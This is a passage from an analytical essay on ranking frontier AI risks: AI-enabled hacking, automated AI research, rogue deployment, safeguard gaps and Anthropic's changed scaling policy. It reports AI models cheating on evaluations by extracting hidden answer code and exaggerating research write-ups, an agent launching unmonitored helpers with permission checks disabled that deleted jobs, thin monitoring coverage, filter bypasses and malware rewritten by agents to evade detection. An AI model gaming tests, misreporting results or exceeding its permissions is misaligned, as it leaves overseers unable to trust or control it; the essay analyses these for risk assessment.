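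Irreversibility alone doesn't make this the top threat. The deaths from an engineered pandemic are irreversible too, and an escaped AI might do little harm. An escaped copy could fall behind as defenders got better models, unless it had enough computing power to improve itself. OpenAI lists self-copying AI only as a research category.

The case for ranking rogue deployment first is strongest for internal deployments, which METR already considered plausible on a small scale in early 2026. A company needs to start keeping secure records of its agents' actions before such a deployment begins, because agents with enough access could alter records made afterwards. It would also need to find and check every model the agents might have influenced. Companies can start on both tasks without knowing whether any current model would try to escape.

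## Have cyberattacks and automated AI research overtaken biology?

In December 2024, Karnofsky included two hacking abilities among his tripwires, but thought the case for very high damage was probably weaker for them than for some other threats. Major cyberattacks had cost tens of billions of dollars in some years, but many years had no such attacks, and damage generally seemed to be falling. His most recent example was NotPetya, malicious software that did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 2017.

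NotPetya relied largely on two exploits, or working methods of attacking a computer through its flaws. Karnofsky thought that if AI made such exploits far more common and defenders couldn't keep up, the damage could plausibly reach tens of billions of dollars a year. That is far less than the trillions he considered plausible for a pandemic. He also thought software developers might be the main users of AI that finds flaws, and might fix them before anyone exploited them.

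Since then, AI models have become able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in well-protected software. Criminals and spies have also used weaker models to attack many victims at once.

### OpenAI's three tiers for hacking

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* divides hacking ability into three tiers:

| Tier | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Give help equivalent to public resources, or useful technical help with known methods of attack |
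| 2 | Greatly help small organisations to attack on a larger scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets |
| 3 | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal |

A hardened system has extra protections that make it difficult to attack. Tier 3 has the same two conditions as the "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and a model needs to meet only one of them. Tier 2 is close to the "High" threshold. OpenAI released the first model it treated as "High" in February 2026, and about seven months later it concluded that Astra was "Critical".

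Tier 2 mainly makes attacks more common, because a small group can do work that used to require a larger staff. Tier 3 also makes the worst attacks more severe, because it exposes systems that very few people could break into before.

### The restricted release of Mythos

AI companies responded to these abilities by limiting who could use them. In February 2026 OpenAI started an invitation-only programme that gives organisations more capable or more permissive models for defensive work. Slashdot's *OpenAI To Limit New Model Release On Cybersecurity Fears* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had similarly limited the release of its Mythos model through Project Glasswing. Google has a programme for vetted defenders too. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* points out that the models businesses can buy openly are therefore deliberately a step behind those the AI companies have.

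These programmes give some defenders a head start. A large software company in one of them can use the strongest model to find and fix flaws in its own products. A small hospital outside them has to wait for its suppliers to find and fix the flaws in theirs, and then install the updates. The head start ends when another developer openly releases an equally capable model, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can prevent.

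### How OpenAI resolved the question about Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI couldn't rule out "Critical" hacking ability in its Astra model, so it slowed the model's development as well as its release. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said this might be the first public example of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically because of hacking. Tests then confirmed the ability, but OpenAI judged its new safeguards sufficient and released Astra 27 days after the first warning, with limits on advanced cybersecurity work.

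OpenAI's system card for Astra, which covers the model's abilities and safeguards, describes the tests. In one, OpenAI's experts told Astra to break into a widely used web browser and supervised it without giving it any ideas. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official version. In a separate test, Astra took less than 12 hours to find a way for an ordinary user to take full control of a hardened operating system.

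Irregular, a security company that also tested Astra, got less alarming results on the best-protected systems. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successful attacks included some on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven "Elite" challenges.

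OpenAI's threshold requires success against "many hardened real-world critical systems", so Astra's rating depends partly on how OpenAI interprets "many" and "hardened". OpenAI chose a cautious interpretation. If it had decided that Astra fell just short, outsiders would have struggled to prove it wrong.

OpenAI also recognises that refusals can't stop every attack. A user can split an attack into steps that each look acceptable and spread them across several conversations or accounts. OpenAI has to connect the steps to catch this, so it has extended its monitoring of high-risk users.

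### What attackers have done with weaker models

Attackers have done serious damage without Mythos or Astra. In September 2026, Anthropic described cyberattacks it had disrupted since December 2025, all of which used its less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The attackers included a hacktivist (someone who hacks for political reasons), individual criminals and a state espionage operator. Anthropic judged that each had attacked several victims in a campaign that would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

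One French-speaking criminal ran an automated system that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys developers had left inside. The criminal used this system and a similar one to get into most of the victim organisations that Anthropic confirmed. Another attacker, apparently from the same criminal collective, broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The attackers also collected login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

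A Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malware. If a product detected it, the agents rewrote the malware until it went undetected. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

These cases are good evidence that AI lets a few people do the work of many, but Anthropic couldn't observe what the same attackers would have achieved without AI. It also selected its most notable cases, and some of the attackers had backing from a criminal network or a state. The laboratory trial in biology measured uplift better because it had a proper comparison group, but it could imitate only part of an attack, while the hacking cases had real victims.

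### Frequent losses and rare disasters

A pandemic that cost $5 trillion would do as much economic damage as 500 cyberattacks the size of NotPetya, or ten such attacks a year for 50 years.

People can also recover from most cyberattacks. A company can restore its files from backups, and frequent attacks show defenders what to fix. Karnofsky left fraud off his list for a similar reason. But AI weakens the defenders' advantage because attackers can react faster too. Anthropic warns that, at least in theory, a group like the Russian one could get around new detections faster than defenders can create them.

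Some losses from cyberattacks are permanent. A company can replace a stolen password within minutes, but a government can't make 300,000 stolen identity records secret again. If an attack shuts down a hospital's equipment and a patient dies, restoring the equipment doesn't undo the harm.

An attack on many systems at once could be much worse than anything in Anthropic's cases. OpenAI considers three catastrophic scenarios:

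- an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software
- the disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure
- a major break-in to international financial systems, with losses of many billions of dollars.

A single flaw in a widely used operating system exposes all its users at once, whereas thousands of separate crimes are unlikely to all go as badly as possible on the same day.

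Even a loss of many billions would usually be far smaller than the cost of a pandemic. A cyberattack could come closer if it cut off power or water over a wide area long enough to kill many people. The death toll would depend on how quickly engineers could restore supplies, which tests of an AI model can't measure.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

The same model can help both attackers and defenders. After Astra broke into the browser and the operating system, OpenAI told it to write reports and fixes for the flaws, and sent the findings to the software's maintainers. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a model trained to find exploitable flaws and develop fixes, for defenders the company trusts.

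But a patch protects nobody until people install it. Suppose an attacker and a software company discover the same flaw on the same day. The attacker needs 12 hours to build an exploit, the company needs a week to release a patch, and a hospital takes another month to install it. If AI cuts the company's week to a day, the hospital is still exposed for about a month.

Defenders may also be slow to notice an attack. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI took a week to learn that its own models had broken into Hugging Face.

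Over a longer period, defenders have some advantages. They can search their own code for flaws before they release it, with a stronger model than most attackers can use, so attackers have to find something they missed. Karnofsky thought that defence might catch up in the long run, but that there could be a lot of damage first. So far, AI has probably helped defenders most at large software companies with access to the best models, and attackers most against organisations that run old software and update it slowly.

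### Why automated AI research is a multiplier

Automated AI research doesn't directly harm anyone, but it could make every other threat arrive sooner. Anthropic gives this as a reason for testing it, arguing that if AI research sped up enough, all the other threats in its policy could "develop very quickly".

If a hypothetical threat has a median arrival time of 24 months and safeguards against it take 18 months to prepare, there is a 41% chance that the threat arrives before the safeguards are ready. If AI progress doubled in speed and the median fell to 12 months, that chance would rise to 65%.

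It would stay at 41% if AI also halved the time needed to prepare the safeguards, so the argument depends on which kinds of work AI speeds up. AI can already write many software repairs quickly. It can help design a vaccine, but doctors still have to test it on people and factories still have to make it. Faster AI research could therefore leave the world less prepared for a biological attack than for a cyberattack, even if it improved both kinds of attack equally.

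Hacking can also increase other threats, because someone who steals a strong model's weights could use the model for biological work. Karnofsky adds that stealing one generation of models could make it easier to steal the next.

### When would AI research count as automated?

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold by replacing the company's researchers at no more than five times the cost of employing them, or by doubling the pace of AI progress. For the second test, the new pace must be twice the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

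If progress sped up gradually, this doubling would probably come well before the fivefold increase specified in OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, although the two companies measure from different starting points.

Making researchers faster doesn't speed up progress by the same amount. Suppose that 80% of the time needed to develop a model is spent on work that AI can do ten times as fast, and the other 20% on work that it can't speed up. Development then takes 28% as long, so progress is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, progress would be only five times as fast, which is OpenAI's "Critical" pace.

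Researchers may already be running into such limits. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* explains that hard-to-automate tasks could slow progress as they take up more of researchers' time, and that computing power could become a more important limit. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists the need to collect data from real-world experiments as another limit.

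### METR's objections to "very low"

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models as "very low". METR reviewed that part of the report and concluded in May that Anthropic's evidence didn't adequately support the rating.

Some of the evidence came from a survey about how people at Anthropic used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, wording and narrow choice of answers. METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's more basic criticism was that the argument as a whole overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of it.

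METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the research, and there were no public reports of the model automating any of the relevant fields. Based on Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. Its agreement applied only to Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and by May Anthropic already had the stronger Mythos Preview.

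### Tests that no longer show progress

By August, Anthropic was less sure of its assessment. Axios reported that the company saw signs that its models' ability to do research was accelerating, and that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

A test stops being useful for measuring progress once models get almost everything right. In May, *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, reported that Mythos Preview had scored 93.9% on SWE-Bench, a well-known set of programming tasks. Most tests contain some faulty questions, so a much better model might not score much higher.

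OpenAI has replaced several of its older tests. In one new test, models try to find 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments. Each bug took experienced researchers hours or days to solve. Astra scored 78%, higher than GPT-5.6 Sol but below the score OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" ability.

Cheating can also make a result hard to interpret. When METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the estimate depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same setup.

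Companies can also look at how much AI helps with real research. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, after receiving fairly vague instructions. It also reports that Anthropic said in June that people made fewer than 10% of the decisions about the direction of work. But people may still have made the decisions that mattered most, since one good choice of research topic could matter more than a hundred routine choices. Help Net Security reports that experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the researchers also had more computing power.

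Epoch AI, a research group, has suggested a more detailed approach that divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates from 0 to 5 how far AI automates each one. The ratings could show which tasks still depend on people and therefore limit the overall speed of research.

### Can AI invent a new training method?

Epoch AI has also tested whether AI can come up with a research idea and make it work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published, which the agents had never seen. The human method trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes.

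The agents ran experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, achieving 15% of the improvement that the human method produced, while Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups exaggerated their results, so companies that rely on AI reports to judge their research progress could be misled.

The experiment used only one human method for comparison, and an AI company could spend much more on such a project. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their results don't show whether they could have invented it.

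This is better evidence against AI fully replacing researchers than against it doubling the pace. An AI with no good ideas of its own can still find bugs and run experiments, which lets people test more of their ideas. METR had criticised Anthropic for overlooking this kind of acceleration.

### Frequency, severity and lead time

Cyberattacks have clearly overtaken biological misuse in frequency. Over about eight months, Anthropic disrupted cyberattacks that had many victims, while the biological cases it found involved suspicious research but no attacks. Frequency isn't a useful measure for automated AI research, which is a continuing change rather than a series of incidents.

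Biology still ranks above hacking for severity because a contagious disease can kill millions of people, whereas hacked computer systems can often be restored from backups. The gap has narrowed since 2024 because a model can now break into some well-protected systems on its own. Automated AI research could be worse than either, since it could make both more dangerous. But nobody can reliably estimate its severity, which depends on which abilities it produces and how well prepared the world is for them.

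If threats are ranked by how soon preparation must start, the order depends on who has to prepare. Organisations with old, unpatched software are already late, because models that can exploit it now exist, though many could still greatly reduce their risk within months. Governments need years to improve vaccine production and outbreak detection, so biological threats are still a reason for them to start long projects now, despite the threat from hacking.

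Automated AI research is the threat that AI companies most need to prepare for early. Anthropic's plans for it include complete records of all critical AI development and a level of security against the world's best-resourced attackers that nobody has yet achieved. The company can't safely wait for progress to double before it starts this work.

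## When does reassurance become complacency?

Complacency is being more confident than the evidence justifies. A smoke alarm may be silent for ten years because there were no fires or because its battery is dead. A family that has never tested the alarm has little reason to feel safe, even if the house never burns down.

A complacent person can still be right. In October 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misaligned models was probably low, but thought the company's evidence fell far short of showing it.

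### What a quiet period can show

Nobody has publicly reported an AI-assisted biological attack in the roughly eighteen months since Anthropic switched on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4, but the lack of reports rules out very little.

Suppose attacks happen at random, at a steady average rate of *r* a year. The chance of seeing none in *n* years is e^(−*rn*). Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate that the silence leaves reasonably possible, known as the 95% upper limit:

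*r* ≈ 3/*n*

Eighteen months without an attack rules out only rates above two a year. That excludes an attack every month, but hardly anyone expected attacks that often. Ruling out a rate of 1% a year would take about 300 years without an attack.

The rates people argue about are much lower than two catastrophes a year. Eighteen months without a catastrophe would be almost certain whether the annual chance were 1% or 0.1%, so that record doesn't help anyone choose between the two estimates.

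The formula is also valid only if the attack rate is constant. Anthropic first judged in 2026 that a model could give real help with known weapons. If only the last six months are relevant, the limit rises to six attacks a year.

A period without disasters may still include many attempts. When Anthropic published its September 2026 findings on misuse, it said it had blocked each malicious activity it identified (Associated Press, 2026). That is good news about those cases, but no company can count the attempts it failed to identify.

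### Eleven months without filters

People can also be complacent about safeguards, assuming that a measure works everywhere because it works where they tested it. Anthropic made this mistake with the filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

AI companies pay outside contractors to talk to their models and rate the answers, then use the results in training. According to The Next Web, which gives the fullest account of the failure, Anthropic's filters did not run on any traffic from these contractors from May 2025, when the company first released a model with the filters, until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access without the filters, and most could hold open-ended conversations with the model. Together they generated about 133 million exchanges.

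The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which stopped the filters from blocking anything or recording what they would have blocked. Anthropic's reviewers therefore had no list of suspicious conversations to look at, and they could not tell from its absence whether nobody had asked for anything dangerous or the filters were not recording.

Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even a relatively unskilled attacker. Anthropic conceded that before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of these vendors. Red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem, would have given that person an excuse to ask dangerous questions.

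After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message the contractors had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same system, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming conversations. They found a handful that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

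Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. Its main reason, according to the security blog ai.rud.is's reading of the report (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026), is that an attacker needs repeated help over weeks, and most of these conversations were short. The review supports this fairly well because it covered all the messages instead of a sample. But the review depends on Sonnet 5 recognising dangerous questions that users have tried to disguise. thezvi also doubts that short conversations are harmless, since an attacker stuck on a single problem might need only one good answer.

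The gap was open when Anthropic published its February 2026 Risk Report, which described the exceptions to its filters in some detail. One life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exempt users, a few hundred other people had exemptions, and US officials with security clearances had a separate service. Anthropic vetted these customers by hand. It also sent identical test questions through Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own systems to check that the filters blocked the same things on each. It expected the filters to be down only rarely.

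Those checks covered only the routes Anthropic had listed, so they missed the largest group of unfiltered users. The company later admitted that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

Such a gap can matter more than the quality of the filter. Suppose people send 1,000 dangerous requests, and the filter covers 95% of traffic and blocks 99% of the dangerous requests it sees. About 60 get through, 50 of them on the traffic with no filter. Improving the filter to 99.9% reduces the total only to about 51, whereas covering the missing traffic reduces it to 10. An attacker who knew about the gap would send every request through it. thezvi says that if someone told him they had got past the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had gone around them instead of defeating them.

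Anthropic drew a similar lesson. It said the discovery implied "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

### How other failures came to light

Anthropic learned of another problem with its contractors from an outside tip in April 2026. A few of them had exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without the biological filters. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the flaw had been open for several weeks by then.

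ai.rud.is describes another incident, in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on computers holding very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start helper agents with their permission checks switched off, and Anthropic was not monitoring any of them. People discovered this when one helper deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic thinks the helper meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. If it had copied something instead, people might not have noticed.

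Even where monitoring exists, it may cover very little. According to ai.rud.is, the break-ins that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating all occurred on traffic where its main monitor checked 0.2% of exchanges. If the monitor picks exchanges independently, the chance that it checks at least one in a run of 100 is only 18%. The office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

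### The pause Anthropic no longer promises

A company's promise to stop if things become too dangerous is less reassuring if the company can change it just before keeping it becomes expensive.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pausing development and release if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability threshold. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped this commitment and set out two lists instead. One contains what the company will do regardless of its competitors, including keeping its existing protections against biological misuse. The other contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone. Strong protection against governments stealing model weights moved to the second list.

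Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- Tests had left its models in a "zone of ambiguity", where the company could no longer show that the risk was low but could not show that it was high either. That made a weak case for asking others to act.
- Governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped, and had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone. It cited a RAND report that called the strongest level of security "currently not possible".

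In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis, Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to avoid admitting that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger a pause. Karnofsky, who had proposed tripwires for the industry in 2024, led the work on the new policy.

One of the old commitments was close to taking effect. The previous policy required Anthropic to make a detailed case about misalignment once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level but that ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, the new policy removed this threshold and kept only a higher one. The company had already promised, though, to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its strongest models whether or not they reached the threshold.

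The strongest complaint is about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic could partly answer this by pointing out that the old policy always had an escape clause. The 2023 version let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and the second version added cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. But the clause was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct the widespread impression that the promise was binding.

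Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new Risk Reports and safety goals that came with them. They think Anthropic could have kept more firm commitments, such as a minimum level of staffing for safety work, without giving up much. Still, they ended up more positive than they began, because they thought dropping the promise openly was better than keeping it and falling behind, or keeping it on paper and using the escape clause when the time came. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) quotes Chris Painter of METR, who reviewed an early draft, as telling TIME that the company was going into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models.

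Anthropic's change wasn't complacent, because the company said it could not keep the danger low by itself and didn't claim that the danger had fallen. The risk of complacency is instead among outsiders who still feel protected by the old promise.

Nine months later, on 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This counts against the fear that the company would never hold back without a binding rule. But the pause applies to releases, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing it, Anthropic's chief executive Amodei (2026) still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He hopes to formalise the company's new voluntary steps over time. On 2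 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of its policy as current, so the company could presumably resume releases without breaking any written commitment.

Amodei also writes of AI's risks that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees. He thinks very small risks would require many years of slower development. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks the slowdown would probably require an agreement with China. Neither can cite a record of companies controlling AI far more capable than people. For now, Amodei's statement is a hope about methods that researchers are still developing, and it shouldn't lower anyone's estimate of the risk.

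### Will a smaller disaster come first?

Some people think they can wait because they expect small incidents to give warning of large ones. Zach Stein-Perlman, who has closely followed AI companies' safety commitments, has made a version of this argument. It justifies waiting only if the threat starts small, people notice it at that stage, and they respond before it grows.

The argument works well for most cybercrime, such as Karnofsky's example of bank fraud, because the first victims notice and complain. The break-ins of 2026 also give it some support. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own records, and both companies tightened their controls though no catastrophe had occurred.

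Waiting for smaller attacks as a warning works badly for a contagious disease. The size of an outbreak depends on how many people each patient infects. If the average is 0.9, ten initial cases lead to about 100 in total and the outbreak dies out. If the average is 2 and nobody intervenes, the same ten cases lead to more than 10,000 new infections in the tenth round of transmission alone. An attacker doesn't have to cause medium-sized epidemics before causing a large one, and earlier failures might happen in a private laboratory, where nobody would report them.

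The theft of a model's weights may have no small first stage either. A thief who succeeds once can make as many copies as they like, and the developer can't take them back. Sabotage by a misaligned AI does have small stages, but the AI would be trying to hide them. The early stages of automated AI research would be visible inside the company, but they might follow one another too quickly for a government to pass a law in time.

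People also have to learn from the warning. COVID-19 was a very large warning of pandemic danger. Researchers gained a lot of experience with rapid vaccines, so thezvi's view that the world learned "at most nothing" from it is too harsh. But outbreak detection and supplier checks still have serious gaps, and another warning might not close them either.

Expecting a warning incident is therefore a poor reason to delay action against biological attacks, because the suspicious research that Anthropic found in 2026 may be all the warning anyone gets. It is a better reason to delay action against ordinary hacking, provided that someone is collecting reports of small incidents and has the power to act on them.

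### What false alarms cost

To avoid complacency, a company could treat every doubt as an emergency, but that would also do harm. OpenAI's alarm about Astra proved correct, but a false alarm would have interrupted just as much work.

False alarms also block useful research. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter that receives only a question about such a toxin can't easily distinguish a drug developer from a poisoner.

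Because malicious users are rare, even an accurate filter mostly stops innocent people. Suppose ten out of a million biology questions come from someone planning an attack. A filter that catches nine of them and wrongly blocks only 1% of the rest will turn away about 10,000 questions from legitimate researchers. If those researchers move to a model with no filter, the company also loses its chance to notice the one among them who meant harm.

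A precaution is still worth its cost when the chance that it prevents a loss is greater than that cost divided by the size of the loss. If a delay costs $100 million and could prevent a loss of $100 billion, it is worthwhile whenever that chance is above 0.1%. A company following this rule would justifiably raise many false alarms.

The calculation changes if each false alarm makes people less likely to respond to a real one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a real warning about another $100 billion loss will come later, and that today's false alarm makes people 1 percentage point less likely to prevent that loss. The expected cost of the lost trust is another $100 million, so the company should wait until the chance is about 0.2%.

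### Do people stop responding to warnings?

Most of the research on this comes from weather warnings, and the results conflict.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of tornado warnings had been false, after allowing for other differences. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%.

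Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, asked residents of the Carolinas about their responses to two hurricanes in 1996 and found that earlier false alarms had little effect on whether they chose to evacuate. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Residents there thought tornado warnings were more accurate than they were, and the actual share of false alarms in a person's county didn't predict whether they took shelter. Oddly, people who believed there were more false alarms were more likely to say they took shelter.

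The casualty study measures the outcome that matters most, but areas with many false alarms may also have tornadoes that are harder to predict or houses that give less protection. The surveys avoid that problem but depend on people describing their own behaviour accurately. Together they suggest that false alarms can weaken people's response to warnings, though people don't start ignoring warnings after only a few false alarms.

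An experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, suggests that giving people probabilities can limit the damage from false alarms. Participants used a temperature forecast and a computer's advice to decide whether to salt a town's roads. They followed the advice less when it had produced more false alarms, but slightly reducing false alarms made little difference. Telling people the probability of freezing improved their decisions more.

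After a tornado warning, everyone knows by the next morning whether a tornado came. When a company says it can't rule out that an AI model could help a novice make a weapon, people may never find out whether it could, and those who dislike the warning can call it false simply because nothing happened. Companies could reduce this problem by giving a rough probability with each warning and saying when they expect to know more. A government that had been told "about 5%" would have less reason to feel misled if the danger turned out not to exist.

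### Signs of justified calm

Reassurance is better justified when someone has tried to prove it wrong. For a model's filters, that means listing every person and program that can reach the model, then sending a forbidden test question by every route. If the filter blocks the question on the main website, that is only weak evidence that it would block the same question from a contractor's account.

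It is also a good sign when a company finds its own failures. Anthropic's record in 2026 was poor by that standard. It learned of the stolen key from a tip, of the unmonitored agents from the damage they did, and of the break-ins after a competitor's disclosure.

Anthropic did better at revising its conclusions. After finding the filter gap, it raised its February risk rating for known biological weapons, although it had found no clear misuse. It also had its model Mythos 5 review a draft of the August report using internal documents, and published the model's criticisms, including that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". A review by the company's own model is no substitute for one by outsiders. Anthropic's policy had allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, to request an outside review since April 2026, but the Trust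 had not done so.

Treating the company that reports most as the most dangerous would punish this openness. The Next Web points out that no rival has published anything comparable about failures in its own safeguards. Rivals may have had fewer failures, or may not have looked for them. thezvi, at first sceptical of the Risk Reports, came to see the August one as mildly good news because he would have expected mistakes at least as bad and hadn't expected Anthropic to disclose them all.

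Reassurance can go out of date even if it was well founded. The August report uses evidence only up to mid-July, and Anthropic released stronger models in November. Anyone relying on the report's "low" ratings in December needs a reason to think they also apply to the newer models.

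## What evidence would justify a change of priority?

A finding justifies moving a threat up the list if the finding would be much more likely to occur when the threat is serious than when it isn't. A finding that is about equally likely either way should not change the ranking, however alarming or comforting it sounds.

### How far one result should move an estimate

Suppose a new AI model has a 10% chance of giving serious uplift to people who want to make a weapon. Its developer gives it a written test that 90% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones would pass. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous and 90 of those would pass, along with 540 of the 900 harmless models. Only 90 of the 630 models that pass would be dangerous, so a pass raises the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 14%.

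If the developer instead runs a trial that 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of harmless ones would pass, 90 of 100 dangerous models and 90 of 900 harmless ones would pass. A pass then raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 50%.

The general rule uses odds:

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if dangerous ÷ chance of the result if harmless)

The fraction in brackets, called the likelihood ratio, is 1.5 for the written test and 9 for the trial. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, so the trial raises the odds to even, or a 50% chance.

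The two methods differ much less when the model fails. Failing the written test lowers the chance from 10% to 2.7%, and failing the trial lowers it to 1.2%.

Several weak results add up only if they are independent. Five independent passes on tests like the written one would raise the chance from 10% to 46%, but if all five tests measure the same thing, they would raise it only to about 14%. Many benchmark scores seem highly correlated even across different subjects, according to an account by one of the people who ran the laboratory trial with 153 novices (METR, 2026). Ten high scores from a developer may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

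A rise in a threat's probability doesn't always change its rank. If another threat has three times its expected loss, a rise from 10% to 14% leaves the order unchanged. A rise from 10% to 50% multiplies its expected loss by five and moves it above the other threat.

### From benchmarks to actual harm

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, are usually the weakest evidence of danger, because they don't show whether a person could put the model's answers to use.

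Expert probing is stronger evidence. Specialists spend days or weeks trying to get a model to do something dangerous, or a safe substitute for it, and they can follow up suspicious results. How much this adds depends on the threat. When Astra broke into a hardened browser for OpenAI's experts, it did most of what a real attacker would want. A virologist's judgment that a model's advice is excellent adds less, because nobody has yet made anything.

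A controlled trial provides stronger evidence because it measures uplift directly. In late 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, by Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, found the existing research "nascent, often speculative in nature" and called for a sound threat model and a robust way to test it. The trial with novices was a large step towards that.

Unlike tests, observed attempts provide evidence that someone wants to do harm and has access to a model. They may provide little evidence of uplift, because the same person might have got just as far without AI. The suspicious research that Anthropic found in 2026 is good evidence that skilled scientists want AI help with such work, but weak evidence of how close anyone is to a weapon.

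Actual harm is the strongest evidence because it shows that every step in the threat model can succeed. Investigators would still have to work out what the AI contributed. If the attacker had a doctorate in virology, the case would be little evidence of what novices could do with AI.

This order has exceptions. A trial with ten people could easily miss a large effect that a careful expert would notice.

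### What the novice trial rules out

Even a good trial is strong evidence against some claims and weak evidence against others. In the novice trial, about as many people finished the central tasks with AI as without it. By a rough calculation from the exact counts, this result is nearly 40 times as likely if AI made no difference as if it added ten percentage points to the success rate, but only about 2.6 times as likely as if AI doubled the rate. Both ratios use whichever underlying success rate fits each claim best. Someone who expected a ten-point gain should therefore have changed their mind, while someone who expected a doubling from a low base had much less reason to.

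The trial could also have underestimated how much AI can help a determined person. Hong and colleagues found that about 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image, though showing a model a photograph of a failed experiment is one of the more useful things a beginner can do. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing human cells, against 62.5% of those without. An attacker would probably be more like these regular attendees. This comparison is less reliable than the main one because access to AI might have affected who stayed.

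### Why the strongest evidence comes late

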